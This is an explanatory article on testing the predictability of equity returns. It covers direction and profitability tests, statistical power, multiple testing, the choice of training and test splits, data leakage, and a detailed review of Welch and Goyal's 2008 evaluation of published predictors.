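Henriksson and Merton's test starts from twice the balanced accuracy, which is 1.17 here and would be about 1 for an unskilled forecaster. The test holds the numbers of up calls and rises fixed and calculates the exact chance that an unskilled forecaster would make at least 40 correct up calls, which is about 7%. The forecaster narrowly fails this test but narrowly passes Pesaran and Timmermann's, which is almost the same, so the record is borderline.

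McNemar's test compares two forecasters over the same periods and uses only the periods in which exactly one of them was right. If only the first was right in b periods and only the second in c periods, the statistic is (b − c)/√(b + c). The invented forecaster differs from the always-up rule only in its 42 down calls, of which 20 were right and 22 wrong. The statistic is therefore −2/√42 = −0.31, so the always-up rule's lead of 2 points is very weak evidence of greater skill.

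### Weighting each call by the return

Anatolyev and Gerko (2005), in *A trading approach to testing for predictability*, take account of how much the market moved. Their investor buys after a positive forecast and bets against the market after a negative one. The test compares the average return of this strategy, A, with the return, B, from making the same proportion of bets in each direction at random:

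A = average of sign(f) × r

B = average of sign(f) × average of r

The difference A − B, divided by its standard error, is the excess profitability statistic. It works out at approximately

EP = √(q(1 − q)) × √n × (average return after up calls − average return after down calls) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of returns. In the invented record, with 58 up calls in 100 years and a standard deviation of 18 points, the average return has to be at least 6.0 points a year higher after up calls than after down calls for the forecaster to pass at the 5% level.

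Anatolyev, in *Nonparametric retrospection and monitoring of predictability of financial returns*, shows that the Anatolyev-Gerko and Pesaran-Timmermann tests have the same form. Both are based on a covariance with the sign of the forecast, but Pesaran and Timmermann use the sign of the return, while Anatolyev and Gerko use the return itself. The Clark-West test is also based on a covariance, between the forecast itself and the return itself.

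The excess profitability test can pass too many unskilled forecasters when volatility changes over time. In simulations by Liu and colleagues with clustered volatility, the 5% version passed unskilled forecasters 7.6% to 8.8% of the time. Setting the threshold with a block bootstrap, which resamples the data in blocks, lowered the rate to between 3.2% and 5.2%. Pincheira, Hardy and Bentancor (2022), in *A Simple Out-of-Sample Test of Predictability against the Random Walk Benchmark*, object to the test's assumption of independence. When the benchmark is a forecast of zero, they also drop B, which should be zero if returns are unpredictable but can be sizeable in practice.

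### How many months each test needs

Suppose a predictor has a true monthly R² of 0.5%, which would be good for the equity premium. For simplicity, assume that returns have a mean of zero and a variance of one, and that the forecaster knows the true slope. The return is then r = f + e, where f is the forecast, with a variance of ρ = 0.005, and e is unpredictable noise. Both f and e are normally distributed, and the benchmark forecast is zero.

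Each test averages some quantity over n months. Its statistic is expected to be √n times the mean of that quantity divided by its standard deviation. For an 80% chance of exceeding 1.645, the expected statistic has to be 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.487. The required number of months is therefore

n = 2.487² / (mean / standard deviation)² = 6.18 / (mean / standard deviation)²

The Clark-West test is based on the average of 2rf, where r has a standard deviation of 1 and f has a standard deviation of √ρ. The mean of 2rf is 2ρ and its standard deviation is about 2√ρ, so the ratio of mean to standard deviation is about √ρ, or 0.0707. The test therefore needs 6.18/0.005, or about 1,240, months of data.

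The plain difference in squared errors is 2rf − f². Subtracting f² cuts the mean from 2ρ to ρ but leaves the standard deviation almost unchanged. This halves the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation, so the test needs four times as many months, about 4,950.

A sign test averages hits. By the arcsine formula, a correlation of 0.0707 gives a hit rate of 52.25%, which is 0.0225 above a coin toss. A single hit or miss has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the ratio of edge to standard deviation is 0.045, and the test needs about 3,050 months of data.

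The excess profitability test averages the return from trading in the direction of the forecast. This return has a mean equal to the average absolute value of the forecast f, which is 0.798 × 0.0707 = 0.056, and a standard deviation of about 1. The test needs about 1,940 months of data to tell skill from luck.

The market's positive average return makes the direction tests much weaker. With Campbell and Thompson's monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.108, only about 6% of the forecasts are negative, so there are few down calls to learn from. The last column repeats the calculation for that case, with the true mean as the benchmark for squared error and Pesaran and Timmermann's statistic as the sign test:

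| Test | Months if the mean is zero | Years | Months with the usual premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark-West | 1,240 | 103 | 1,240 |
| Excess profitability | 1,940 | 162 | 4,750 |
| Sign test | 3,050 | 254 | 7,400 |
| Plain difference in squared errors | 4,950 | 412 | 4,950 |

US monthly data from 1926 cover about 1,200 months, and some of those are needed to estimate the first slope. Even the most sensitive test therefore has less than an 80% chance of detecting a good predictor. With 50 years of test data, the Clark-West test reaches 80% power only if the predictor's true R² is at least about 1%. Failure to reject the null hypothesis is therefore weak evidence against a predictor, which matters in the dispute over Welch and Goyal's results.

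These figures are also optimistic, because in practice the forecaster has to estimate the slope. Liu and colleagues simulated returns that depend on the previous return with a true R² of 1.6%, and made 900 forecasts from rolling windows of 100 observations. At the 5% level, Pesaran and Timmermann's test detected the relationship 29% of the time and the excess profitability test 40%. If the forecaster knew the true slope, the same formulas would give detection rates of 78% and 91%.

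The difference in power makes studies harder to compare. *Re-assessing international stock return predictability* (Siliverstovs, 2017) used both direction tests to check an earlier finding, based on the Clark-West test, that last month's US return helps to forecast returns in ten other industrialised countries. It found only limited support. The effect may be fragile, but the direction tests are weaker and would often miss a real effect.

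### Returns over overlapping years

Researchers often forecast the return over the next 12 months and repeat the forecast every month. Consecutive returns then share 11 of their 12 months, so 480 monthly forecasts contain far less information than 480 forecasts of non-overlapping returns.

If monthly returns are independent, annual returns that start k months apart have a correlation of 1 − k/12. Together, these correlations make the variance of the average 12 times what it would be for independent observations. The 480 forecasts are therefore worth about 40 independent ones, and a researcher who ignores the overlap understates the standard error by a factor of √12, or about 3.5. The same holds for score differences that are as strongly correlated over time as the returns, so a reported t-statistic of 3.5 would be about 1 after correcting for the overlap.

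The usual remedy is to include the correlations in the standard error. For forecasts h months ahead, the Diebold-Mariano test uses

variance of the average = (1/n) × [γ(0) + 2 × (γ(1) + … + γ(h − 1))]

where γ(k) is the covariance between score differences k months apart. In short samples this estimate is unreliable, so Harvey and colleagues suggested multiplying the statistic by √((n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n)/n). With 12-month returns and 120 forecasts, that reduces it by about 10%. Clark and West found the bootstrap distinctly better than the normal threshold for multi-period forecasts when samples were relatively small.

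Longer horizons bring higher R² values but don't reduce the years of data needed. If the expected return barely changes within a year, a monthly R² of 0.5% becomes an annual R² of about 6%. By the same formula, the Clark-West test then needs 6.18/0.06, or 103 independent years, as many as with monthly returns.

### When researchers try many predictors

A threshold of 1.645 is right for one predictor chosen in advance. With 20 useless predictors and independent tests, the chance that at least one passes at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) makes the same calculation for a similar case outside finance.

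One response is to limit the chance of even a single false positive. The Bonferroni correction does this by dividing the significance level by the number of tests. Holm's version is slightly less strict. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) applies Holm's version to nine candidate predictors, as a standard of comparison for AI agents searching simulated returns for predictability. At the 5% level, the smallest p-value must be below 5%/9, the next below 5%/8, and so on until one fails.

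Another response is to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the predictors that pass. In the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, the researcher ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the kth p-value with a limit of 5% × k divided by the number of tests. The predictor with the largest p-value below its limit passes, along with every predictor with a smaller p-value.

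In Liu and colleagues' simplest regressions, two of the 12 predictors had Clark-West p-values below 5%: long-term government bond returns (3.2%) and the Treasury bill rate (4.3%). None of the 12 passes the Bonferroni correction, which requires a p-value below 0.42%, or the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. However, five of the p-values are below 10%, when luck would produce about one. The predictors overlap, which weakens this evidence, but it suggests that some of them may contain information, even though the tests cannot identify which.

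White's reality check handles overlapping predictors. The researcher calculates each model's average gain over the benchmark and notes the largest. A bootstrap then resamples blocks of months, keeping all the models' results for a given month together, and subtracts each model's original average gain so that no model has a true advantage. The largest average gain in each resample shows how well the best of many useless models can do by luck. The p-value is the share of resamples in which this gain exceeds the largest gain in the original data.

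Neuhierl and Schlusche, in *Data snooping and market-timing rule performance*, applied this check and several refinements of it to a large set of rules for moving in and out of the market. Individual rules beat buying and holding by a significant margin when tested alone, but their advantage was generally no longer significant after correcting for data snooping.

The results for the equity premium are similar. *Data snooping in equity premium prediction* (Dichtl, Drobetz and colleagues, 2021) tested forecasting strategies that had all beaten the historical mean in earlier publications. After correction for multiple testing, almost none beat it out-of-sample. A few strategies, all based on the sum-of-the-parts method, produced significant gains for investors even after transaction costs. This method separately forecasts the components of the return, such as dividends and earnings growth.

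Correcting for multiple tests reduces power as well as false positives. Goyal, Welch and Zafirov studied 46 variables. For the best of 46 independent tests, the 5% critical value rises from 1.645 to about 3.06. The Clark-West test would then need about 3,050 months of data to detect an R² of 0.5% with 80% power, two and a half times as many as without the correction. A strict correction will therefore discard most real predictors of this strength along with the false ones.

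Checking one predictor repeatedly is also a form of multiple testing. A researcher who recalculates a test every month can stop at the most favourable date. Anatolyev scales down the statistics from early in the sample, when there is little data, and derives a threshold of 1.96 for a one-sided 5% test in this case.

New data can help with problems that corrections cannot fix. Hollstein, Prokopczuk and Tharann (2025) use more than 54,000 monthly observations from 81 countries to check whether methods that work for the United States also work elsewhere. National markets move together, so the effective sample is smaller than 54,000. If the monthly gains over the benchmark had a correlation of 0.25 between every pair of countries, 81 markets would give about as much information as four independent ones.

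Every correction also depends on knowing how many predictors researchers tried, including unpublished ones. LeCompte (2026), in *False Discovery Iceberg in Finance Research?*, reports that Marcos Lopez de Prado and Frank Fabozzi argue that readers cannot determine the false discovery rate from published in-sample statistics when researchers have searched for and selected their results beforehand. A correction for the 12 or 46 predictors in a study may therefore still be too lenient, because earlier researchers chose many of them after looking at much of the same data.

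## The choice of split between training and test data

Even a researcher who tests a single predictor, chosen in advance, has to decide which years to estimate the model on and which to evaluate it on. The estimation period must be long enough to give a reliable first estimate of the slope, and the evaluation period must be long enough to be representative. Welch and Goyal admit that any choice is arbitrary in the end.

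### Fixed, rolling and expanding windows

With a fixed split, the researcher estimates the model once, and the test measures how well those coefficients forecast returns over the whole test period. With a rolling or expanding window, the researcher re-estimates the coefficients at each date, so the test measures how well a forecaster would have done by updating the model. Fixed splits are common for neural networks because retraining them every month takes a lot of computation.

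The expanding window is the best choice if the relation between predictor and return never changes, because it uses the most data, but if the relation drifts, old data pull the estimated slope toward an outdated value.

Suppose a predictor explains 1% of the variance of monthly returns for 40 years and then stops working entirely. The error in the slope adds approximately this much to the expected squared forecast error, as a share of the return variance:

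(share of the window from before the change)² × 1% + 1/(months in the window)

| | Fixed split (480 months) | Expanding window | Rolling, 240 months | Rolling, 120 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the change | 0.21% | 0.21% | 0.42% | 0.83% |
| 5 years after | 1.21% | 0.98% | 0.98% | 1.08% |
| 10 years after | 1.21% | 0.81% | 0.67% | 0.83% |
| 20 years after | 1.21% | 0.58% | 0.42% | 0.83% |

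The first row omits the first term because the old slope still applies. Ten years after the change, the 120-month window contains no outdated data, but its slope estimate is so noisy that it does no better than the expanding window, whose data are mostly outdated. While the relation held, the 120-month window added four times as much error as the expanding window. Only the 240-month window has a clear advantage after ten years, and a forecaster would not have known in advance that a change was coming.

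Inoue, Jin and Rossi (2014), in *Rolling Window Selection for Out-of-Sample Forecasting with Time-Varying Parameters*, ask whether to forecast inflation with the last 30 years of data or the last 10, and note that forecasting performance is often quite sensitive to this choice.

The length of the window can determine whether a forecast beats its benchmark. Rossi and Inoue (2012), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, give the example of a rolling average compared with a forecast of zero. For US market returns, the two perform equally well at the window length of about 86 months calculated earlier. A 60-month average should therefore do worse than the zero forecast and a 120-month average should do better, although both estimate the same mean.

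### Choosing among models on validation data

Researchers who compare several models need three sets of data. They estimate each model on the training data, choose among the models on the validation data and score the chosen one on the test data. For example, Sitaula and Opitz forecast the S&P 500 in *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (2026) with networks trained on data from 2006 to 2021. They set aside the last tenth of that period to choose settings such as the learning rate, and tested the networks on the 966 trading days up to July 2025.

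The best model's validation score is too optimistic because the researcher chose the model for that score. Over 120 months, the hit rate of forecasts made by coin toss has a standard error of 0.5/√120, or 4.6 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution averages 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the best of 20 models whose forecasts are coin tosses should score about 58.5% in validation, even though its expected hit rate on new data is 50%. The chance that at least one of the 20 reaches 60% in validation is roughly 30%.

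| Coin-tossing models tried | Expected hit rate of the best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% |
| 5 | 55.3% |
| 20 | 58.5% |
| 100 | 61.4% |

Luck raises the best model's hit rate less when the models make similar forecasts. If the hit rates of the 20 models have a pairwise correlation of 0.8, the best should score about 53.8%.

Selection inflates the out-of-sample R² in the same way. Suppose 20 useless models make forecasts that vary around the true mean, with a variance of 0.5% of the return variance. Each has an expected R² of −0.5% against that mean, with a standard error of about 1.3 points over 120 months. The best of the 20 should have a validation R² of about +1.9%, which is nearly four times the score of a good monthly predictor. Its expected R² on new data is still −0.5%.

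One of Welch and Goyal's methods works much like selection on validation data. Each year it selects, from all combinations of their predictors, the one with the smallest total squared forecast error so far. The selection uses only past data, but the resulting annual forecasts had an out-of-sample R² of −22.50%.

The hit rate and MSFE can also pick different winners from the same validation data. Suppose the historical mean is 0.5% a month and a regression's forecasts stray too far from it. The researcher considers keeping all of each departure from the mean, half of it or a quarter. A ridge regression does something similar when the researcher raises its penalty. Invented results for 120 validation months might look like this:

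| Share of departure kept | Out-of-sample R² | "Down" calls | Correct "down" calls | Hits compared with always-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | −1.5% | 31 | 17 | +3 |
| Half | 0.0% | 12 | 7 | +2 |
| A quarter | +0.2% | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Squared error is lowest when the forecasts keep a quarter of their departure from the mean, because the full departures are somewhat related to returns but about four times too large. The hit rate is highest when the forecasts keep the full departure, because shrinking them toward a positive mean turns nearly all the "down" calls into "up" calls, including the 17 correct ones.

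The model with the higher hit rate leads by only three hits, which is not statistically significant (McNemar's statistic is 3/√31, or 0.54). It makes sense to select the model with the same score that will be used to evaluate it on the test data, and to name that score beforehand. A researcher who tries both scores and reports the more flattering one has made another selection, this time based on the test results.

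### When the start date decides the result

Welch and Goyal began their forecasts either 20 years after a predictor's data started or in 1965, and in a further version discarded all data from before 1927. The start date could change the sign of the out-of-sample R²:

| Predictor (start of data) | Return forecast | Earlier start | Forecasts from 1965 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings-price ratio (1927) | 1 year | +3.41% (from 1947) | −3.15% |
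| Dividend yield (1927) | 1 year | −16.65% (from 1947) | −6.44% |
| Stock variance (1885) | 1 year | −27.14% | −2.44% |
| Term spread (1920) | 5 years | −26.52% | +10.46% |
| Default yield spread (1919) | 5 years | −59.33% | +4.97% |

The earnings-price ratio is company earnings divided by share prices. The term spread is the long-term government bond yield minus the Treasury bill rate, and the default yield spread is the yield on riskier corporate bonds minus the yield on safer ones.

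These R² values include a penalty for the regression's extra coefficient. With only 41 annual forecasts, the penalty is about 2.6 percentage points. Without it, the earnings-price ratio's R² would be roughly −0.6% in the test starting in 1965 and +5.1% in the one starting in 1947. The ratio therefore did about as well as the historical mean in the shorter test and clearly better in the longer one.

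Starting the test period earlier improved the earnings-price ratio's results but worsened the dividend yield's. Welch and Goyal's plots, which use data starting in 1872, suggest why. The earnings-price ratio forecast well from the Second World War to the late 1970s, so a test that starts in 1965 misses many of its good years. The dividend yield made large errors from 1958 to 1965, most of which the later test excludes. Stock variance forecast very poorly between 1930 and 1933, a period that only the longer test includes.

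The two five-year results deserve less weight. Forecasts from 1965 to 2005 cover only about eight separate five-year periods, and the term spread's score turns negative again if the data begin in 1927 and the forecasts in 1947.

The end date can also matter. Welch and Goyal found that moving the sample's final year slightly could change whether the share of equity in companies' new financing was a significant predictor. They attribute part of a dispute between two other research teams to this sensitivity.

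### Testing across every split and window

A researcher who tries several start dates for the test period and reports the best result has a higher chance of a false positive than the stated 5%. Hansen and Timmermann calculate how much higher in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation* (2012). They point out that the problem can arise even if each researcher tries only one date, because the profession has tried many and later researchers know which worked.

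They study expanding-window forecasts with a statistic similar to MSE-F, the total reduction in squared error divided by the variance of the errors. Let s be the share of the data used for the first estimate. For one useless predictor, if the variance of the errors is constant, the statistic in large samples behaves like

√(1 − s) × (Z₁² − Z₂²) + ln(s)

where Z₁ and Z₂ are independent draws from a standard bell curve. The term ln(s) is the average loss from estimating a useless slope, as in the earlier calculation for MSE-F. The first term averages zero, and its spread shrinks as the evaluation period gets shorter.

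How unusual a given value of the statistic is therefore depends on the split. To compare splits, Hansen and Timmermann convert each result to a p-value and take the smallest. When they search every split between 10% and 90% of the data with one useless predictor in the model, the smallest p-value is below 5% in 15% of cases. With five useless predictors, the rate is nearly 22%. To keep the false-positive rate at 5% for a single predictor, the smallest p-value has to be below 1.3%.

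False positives are most common when the test period starts late. Searching only the splits between 80% and 90% of the data produces them more than 10% of the time. Real predictability is easiest to detect when the test period starts early, so Hansen and Timmermann favour a long evaluation period. That suits a researcher testing whether the true slope is zero, because the test's thresholds allow for estimation error. If the aim is to measure how accurate the forecasts were, however, a long evaluation period includes years when the slope was still very poorly estimated.

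One example uses monthly US stock returns from 1926 to 2010. The default yield spread looks like a useful predictor if the test starts between the early 1950s and the early 1970s, but not if it starts earlier or later. Its smallest p-value across start dates is 3.4%, but after correcting for trying many start dates, the result is not significant even at the 10% level. The dividend yield, with a smallest p-value below 0.1%, remains significant after the correction.

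Rossi and Inoue study the same problem for the length of the estimation window. In simulations with 200 observations, they tried every rolling window from 30 to 170 observations and kept the most favourable result. Tests with a nominal 5% level then gave false positives 17.5% to 25.3% of the time, depending on the type of test. With only five window lengths, the false positive rate was still above 13%.

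They propose two tests that account for the search, one based on the largest statistic across all window lengths and the other on the average. For a two-sided comparison of models that are not nested, with windows between 15% and 85% of the data, the 5% threshold is 2.75 for the largest statistic, instead of 1.96, and 1.74 for the average.

These tests can also find predictability that a single window would miss, for example when a relation holds for only part of the sample. Rossi and Inoue compared two economic models of exchange rates with a forecast of no change. With the 120-month window used in earlier work, each model was significantly more accurate than the no-change forecast in only two countries. Their tests found much stronger evidence of predictability, mainly from shorter windows, even after correcting for having tried many window sizes.

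Kolev and Karapandza (2017), in *Out-of-sample equity premium predictability and sample split–invariant inference*, doubt that such thresholds suit slow-moving predictors whose unexpected changes are correlated with returns, such as the dividend-price ratio. They simulated 1,200 months of data with such a predictor and found that Rossi and Inoue's tests, which should give false positives 5% of the time, did so 13.25% of the time with the largest statistic and 9.81% with the average. They extend the criticism to Hansen and Timmermann's thresholds, so the dividend yield's success is less secure than its p-value implies.

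Kolev and Karapandza instead simulate 9,999 artificial histories that preserve these features but contain no predictability, and calculate the Clark-West statistic at every split from 5% to 95% of the data. For their 21 predictors of the equity premium, the result varies greatly with the split. Results based on the average or the largest statistic across all splits broadly agree with in-sample tests. A joint test of all 21 predictors rejects the hypothesis that none of them has predictive power, which Kolev and Karapandza present as contrary to Welch and Goyal's results. The conflict is smaller than it seems, because the Clark-West test measures whether a predictor contains information, while Welch and Goyal also asked whether an investor could have used it.

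### Leakage from the test period

Leakage occurs when information from the test period gets into the training data. A chronological split does not rule it out.

Overlapping returns are one way that information from the test period can leak into the training data. Someone who forecasts the next 12 months' return at the end of December 2000 can train on predictor values up to December 1999, because the return that followed the December 1999 value has just become known. Training on values up to November 2000 would add 11 returns that run into 2001. The last of these shares 11 of its 12 months with the return being forecast. If monthly returns are independent, the two have a correlation of 11/12, so a suitably scaled copy of one would give an R² of 84% as a forecast of the other. A chronological split limits this problem to the first 11 test forecasts, but a random split can affect almost all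 of them, since most test returns then have a near-duplicate in the training data.

Normalisation can also let information from the test period into the forecasts. Many researchers rescale a predictor by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Calculating these from the full sample does not change the forecasts of an ordinary least-squares regression, because the constant and slope adjust. It can change the forecasts of ridge regressions, neural networks and any rule that compares a predictor with its average. In Kolev and Karapandza's data, the dividend-price ratio has a typical value of 3.6%, partly because it fell to 1.1% around 2000, which a forecaster in 1950 could not have known.

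Revised data cause a subtler problem. Statistical offices often revise figures for output, consumption and employment long after first publishing them, so a series downloaded today contains numbers that forecasters did not have at the time. Lagging the series by a month accounts for the publication delay but not for the revisions. To avoid using revised numbers, the researcher needs archived copies of the data as they stood at each date. The consumption-wealth ratio can also contain information from after the forecast date if its coefficients are estimated from the full sample.

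Sitaula and Opitz estimate how much poor evaluation can make forecasts look more accurate than they are. Their models predict the next day's closing level of the S&P 500. Some earlier studies smoothed the price series with a wavelet filter, which removes short-term fluctuations, and then measured errors against the smoothed prices. A smoothed price usually depends on both earlier and later prices, and is easier to predict than the real one. Sitaula and Opitz estimate that this lowers the measured error by 10 to 20 index points. Reporting only the best of 10 to 30 training runs lowers it by another 1 to 3 points. Together, these practices can reduce the root mean squared error from about 55 points to about 34.

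Many studies also omit a comparison with the naive forecast that tomorrow's close will equal today's, which had a typical error of 53.16 points. An error of 34 points would look like a 36% improvement on that forecast, but the properly measured error of 55 points is slightly worse.

With these practices removed, no model had a lower average error than the naive forecast:

| Forecast | Typical error (index points) |
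|---|---|
| Naive | 53.16 |
| Best recurrent network (three layers) | 53.97 |
| Best LSTM network | 54.06 |
| Best linear regression | 54.63 |

An LSTM is a recurrent network with a longer memory. Each network's figure is an average over 30 training runs. The best of the 180 runs of single-layer recurrent networks had an error of 52.99, just below the naive forecast's, but every network of that type averaged above 56. Reporting only the best run could have made it look as if these networks beat the naive forecast.

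Sitaula and Opitz chose the best of 24 network designs by their errors on the test data, which favours the networks and makes their failure more convincing. Some leakage may also remain, though it too would have helped the models. The inputs include the monthly unemployment rate, which they spread over the days of its reporting period. If January's rate fills the days of January, the models were given it before its publication in February.

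The fixed split may have put the networks at a disadvantage. The index climbed from about 4,500 to more than 6,000 during the test period, well above anything in the training data, and the networks were not retrained. The differences in accuracy are also too small to show that the naive forecast is better. Sitaula and Opitz tried two network designs and averaged the forecasts of ten networks for each. Neither average differed significantly in accuracy from the naive forecast on the Diebold-Mariano test.

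### Walk-forward evaluation and its limits

Walk-forward evaluation repeats training, validation and testing on successively later data. A researcher with data from 1927 might train models on 1927 to 1946, choose the best one on 1947 to 1951 and test it on 1952 to 1956. The researcher then repeats the process five years later, with either an expanding or a rolling training period. By 2021 this gives 14 test periods, which together form one long record of forecasts. Cheung's three training and test periods followed the same principle.

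When returns overlap, the researcher also leaves a gap before each validation and test period. For 12-month returns forecast every month, the researcher drops the last 11 observations before the first forecast. For one-month returns, no gap is needed if the predictors were already public.

Walk-forward evaluation keeps later data out of each forecast, but it does not prevent overfitting. Jacquier, Muhle-Karbe and Mulligan (2025) make this point in *In-Sample and Out-of-Sample Sharpe Ratios for Linear Predictive Models*, which studies how much of a trading strategy's in-sample Sharpe ratio remains on new data. Part of the in-sample profit comes from fitting the noise in past returns, and on new data that part averages zero. In their simulation of trading in commodity futures, a model estimated on ten years of data keeps about 30% of its in-sample Sharpe ratio, mainly because it has many parameters.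 The proportion is higher with more data and stronger predictors, and lower with more predictors. The same pattern appears in Goyal, Welch and Zafirov's data on the equity premium.

Walk-forward evaluation also cannot undo choices that researchers made with hindsight. A model tested on data from 1952 onward may use a predictor that somebody proposed in the 1980s because it had predicted returns since the Second World War. If researchers repeat the walk-forward test with new settings until the results look good, the test data become validation data.

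All 14 test periods also come from a single history with few major upheavals. The oil-shock recession of 1973 to 1975 falls entirely within the 1972 to 1976 test period. A predictor that worked in that recession has succeeded in only one such episode, even if it made many monthly forecasts during it. Moving the dates or shortening the test periods would not add more such episodes to the data.

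## Welch and Goyal's 2008 test of return predictors

By the early 2000s, most readers of research on the equity premium believed it could be predicted, but it was unclear which variables predicted it. Studies used different predictors, periods and methods, and some of their results conflicted. Welch and Goyal ran the same tests on the published predictors, with data extended to 2005, and found that most of them forecast the premium worse than its historical mean did.

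### Predictors, data and tests

The annual tests cover 16 single predictors. Eight come from share prices and company accounts:

- the dividend-price ratio, the dividend yield and the earnings-price ratio
- the payout ratio (dividends divided by earnings)
- stock variance (the sum of squared daily returns)
- the book-to-market ratio (the accounting value of the companies in the Dow Jones average divided by their market value)
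- net share issuance, relative to the value of the market
- equity issuing, the share of equity in companies' new financing

Six come from the bond market: the Treasury bill rate, the yield and the return on long-term government bonds, the term spread, the default yield spread, and the default return spread (the return on corporate bonds minus the return on government bonds). The last two are inflation and the investment-capital ratio, which is business investment divided by the capital stock.

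Welch and Goyal also tested a regression on all the variables together, a method that picks the combination with the best forecasting record so far, and two versions of the consumption-wealth ratio.

Each model forecasts the logarithmic excess return of the S&P 500, including dividends, over the next month, year or five years. Annual data go back to 1872 for some predictors, and monthly data begin in 1927. Welch and Goyal re-estimated each regression on an expanding window and compared its forecasts with the historical mean. They used three estimation periods, which differ in when the data or the forecasts begin. Unless stated otherwise, the scores here come from the longest test, in which forecasts begin 20 years after the data begin.

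To judge significance, Welch and Goyal generated 10,000 artificial histories for most predictors. In these histories, the return is a constant plus a random shock, so nothing predicts it. The predictor depends on its own previous value and another shock. They drew both shocks from the residuals of the actual data, preserving the correlation between them. A predictor's actual score is significant at the 5% level if fewer than 5% of the artificial histories produce one as good. This method guards against the false positives that slow-moving predictors such as the dividend-price ratio can cause.

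The penalty for extra coefficients mentioned earlier is the standard adjustment for degrees of freedom, which the article applies both in-sample and out-of-sample:

adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²) × (T − 1) / (T − k)

Here T is the number of observations and k the number of coefficients, including the constant. (The article prints this formula incorrectly, but the standard version fits its worked example, in which three predictors and just over 400 months turn an R² of 0.40% into −0.34%.)

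Adjusting R² for the number of coefficients makes sense in-sample, where an extra coefficient always improves the fit. Out-of-sample, the adjustment penalises a model a second time, because errors in the estimated slope have already made the forecasts worse. With 60 annual forecasts and one predictor, it lowers R² by about 1.7 percentage points, so a model can beat the historical mean and still have a negative adjusted R². Welch and Goyal also report the difference in root mean squared error, which has no such penalty.

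### Reading the cumulative error plot

An R² for a whole test period does not show when a model did well. For each predictor, Welch and Goyal therefore plot a line whose height at date u is

height(u) = Σ [(r(t) − m(t))² − (r(t) − f(t))²], summed over all forecasts up to u

The line shows the historical mean's total squared error so far minus the model's. It rises when the model's forecast was closer to the actual return and falls when the mean's was closer. In the earlier four-month example, the monthly gains were 3.25, 2.01, −1.36 and 0.29, so the line would go from 3.25 to 5.26, 3.90 and then 4.19. In the example for 1991, the dividend-price regression missed by 17.5 percentage points and the historical mean by 15.7, so the line would drop by about 60 squared percentage points.

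The change in the curve's height between two dates gives the result of a test covering only the years between them. To start in 1965, a reader can move the zero line to the curve's height in that year, which the plots mark on the right-hand axis.

A second, dotted line shows the in-sample comparison, with the regression and the average both estimated on the full record. If the out-of-sample line falls while the dotted line rises, the slope may have been hard to estimate from the data available at the time. If both fall, even a slope estimated with hindsight did worse than the average in those years, which suggests that the relation had changed or had never existed.

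Welch and Goyal would trust a predictor that was significant in-sample, performed reasonably well out-of-sample, and had a line that drifted upwards over the whole period. The rise should not come from one short, unusual episode, and it should continue through the most recent decades.

The plot shows more clearly when a model succeeded than why. It adds up noisy yearly gains, so even a useless predictor's line can rise or fall for decades by chance.

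Researchers still use these plots, as Welch and Goyal urged. *Estimating the Stochastic Discount Factor from Option Prices* (2026) plots forecasts derived from option prices against four alternatives, including the historical mean. *Skewness Dispersion and Stock Market Returns* (2026) plots forecasts from a single new predictor against the historical mean. It reports R² without the degrees-of-freedom adjustment, so its scores are not directly comparable with Welch and Goyal's.

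### Annual forecasts

Twelve of the 16 single predictors were not significant even in-sample, at the 10% level. In the table, the error reduction is the historical mean's root mean squared error minus the model's, in percentage points a year:

| Predictor | Data from | In-sample R² | Out-of-sample R² | Error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default yield spread | 1919 | −1.18% | −3.29% | −0.14 |
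| Inflation | 1919 | −1.00% | −4.07% | −0.20 |
| Stock variance | 1885 | −0.76% | −27.14% | −2.33 |
| Payout ratio | 1872 | −0.75% | −4.33% | −0.31 |
| Long-term bond yield | 1919 | −0.63% | −7.72% | −0.47 |
| Term spread | 1920 | 0.16% | −2.42% | −0.07 |
| Treasury bill rate | 1920 | 0.34% | −3.37% | −0.14 |
| Default return spread | 1926 | 0.40% | −2.16% | −0.03 |
| Dividend-price ratio | 1872 | 0.49% | −2.06% | −0.11 |
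| Dividend yield | 1872 | 0.91% | −1.93% | −0.10 |
| Long-term bond return | 1926 | 0.99% | −11.79% | −0.76 |
| Earnings-price ratio | 1872 | 1.08% | −1.78% | −0.08 |

All twelve predictors forecast returns worse than the historical mean did, but often only slightly. The dividend-price ratio raised the typical error by 0.11 points, from about 18 points. Without the adjustment, the ratio's out-of-sample R² would be about −1.2%.

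Its plot shows that the ratio did slightly worse than the mean from 1905 to the Second World War, well from then until 1975, about as well as the mean until the mid-1990s, and badly after that.

Four single predictors and the regression on all the variables were significant in-sample. The table also shows how well the in-sample regression fitted the years in the forecast test, leaving out the first 20 years of data:

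| Predictor | In-sample R², all years | In-sample R², forecast years | Out-of-sample R² | Error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book-to-market ratio | 3.20% | 1.13% | −1.72% | −0.01 |
| Investment-capital ratio | 6.63% | −0.25% | −1.77% | +0.07 |
| Net share issuance | 8.15% | −4.21% | −5.07% | −0.26 |
| Equity issuing | 9.15% | 2.81% | 2.04% | +0.30 |
| All variables | 13.81% | 2.62% | −139.03% | −5.97 |

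One or two of 16 useless predictors would pass at the 10% level by luck alone. In Welch and Goyal's test, four passed, two of them at the 1% level, but earlier researchers had picked these predictors from much of the same data.

Much of the in-sample fit came from the first 20 years. Both issuance measures did well in the early 1930s, before the forecasts began. Net share issuance fitted the forecast years worse than a constant even with a slope estimated from the full sample, so the limited data available at the time of each forecast cannot fully explain its poor forecasts.

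Only equity issuing had a significant positive out-of-sample R², 2.04%, and its R² was −1.00% when forecasts began in 1965. Malcolm Baker and Jeffrey Wurgler had proposed equity issuing as evidence that companies time their fund-raising to suit market conditions. Welch and Goyal accept that in-sample results matter more for that purpose, so poor out-of-sample forecasts would not refute the idea.

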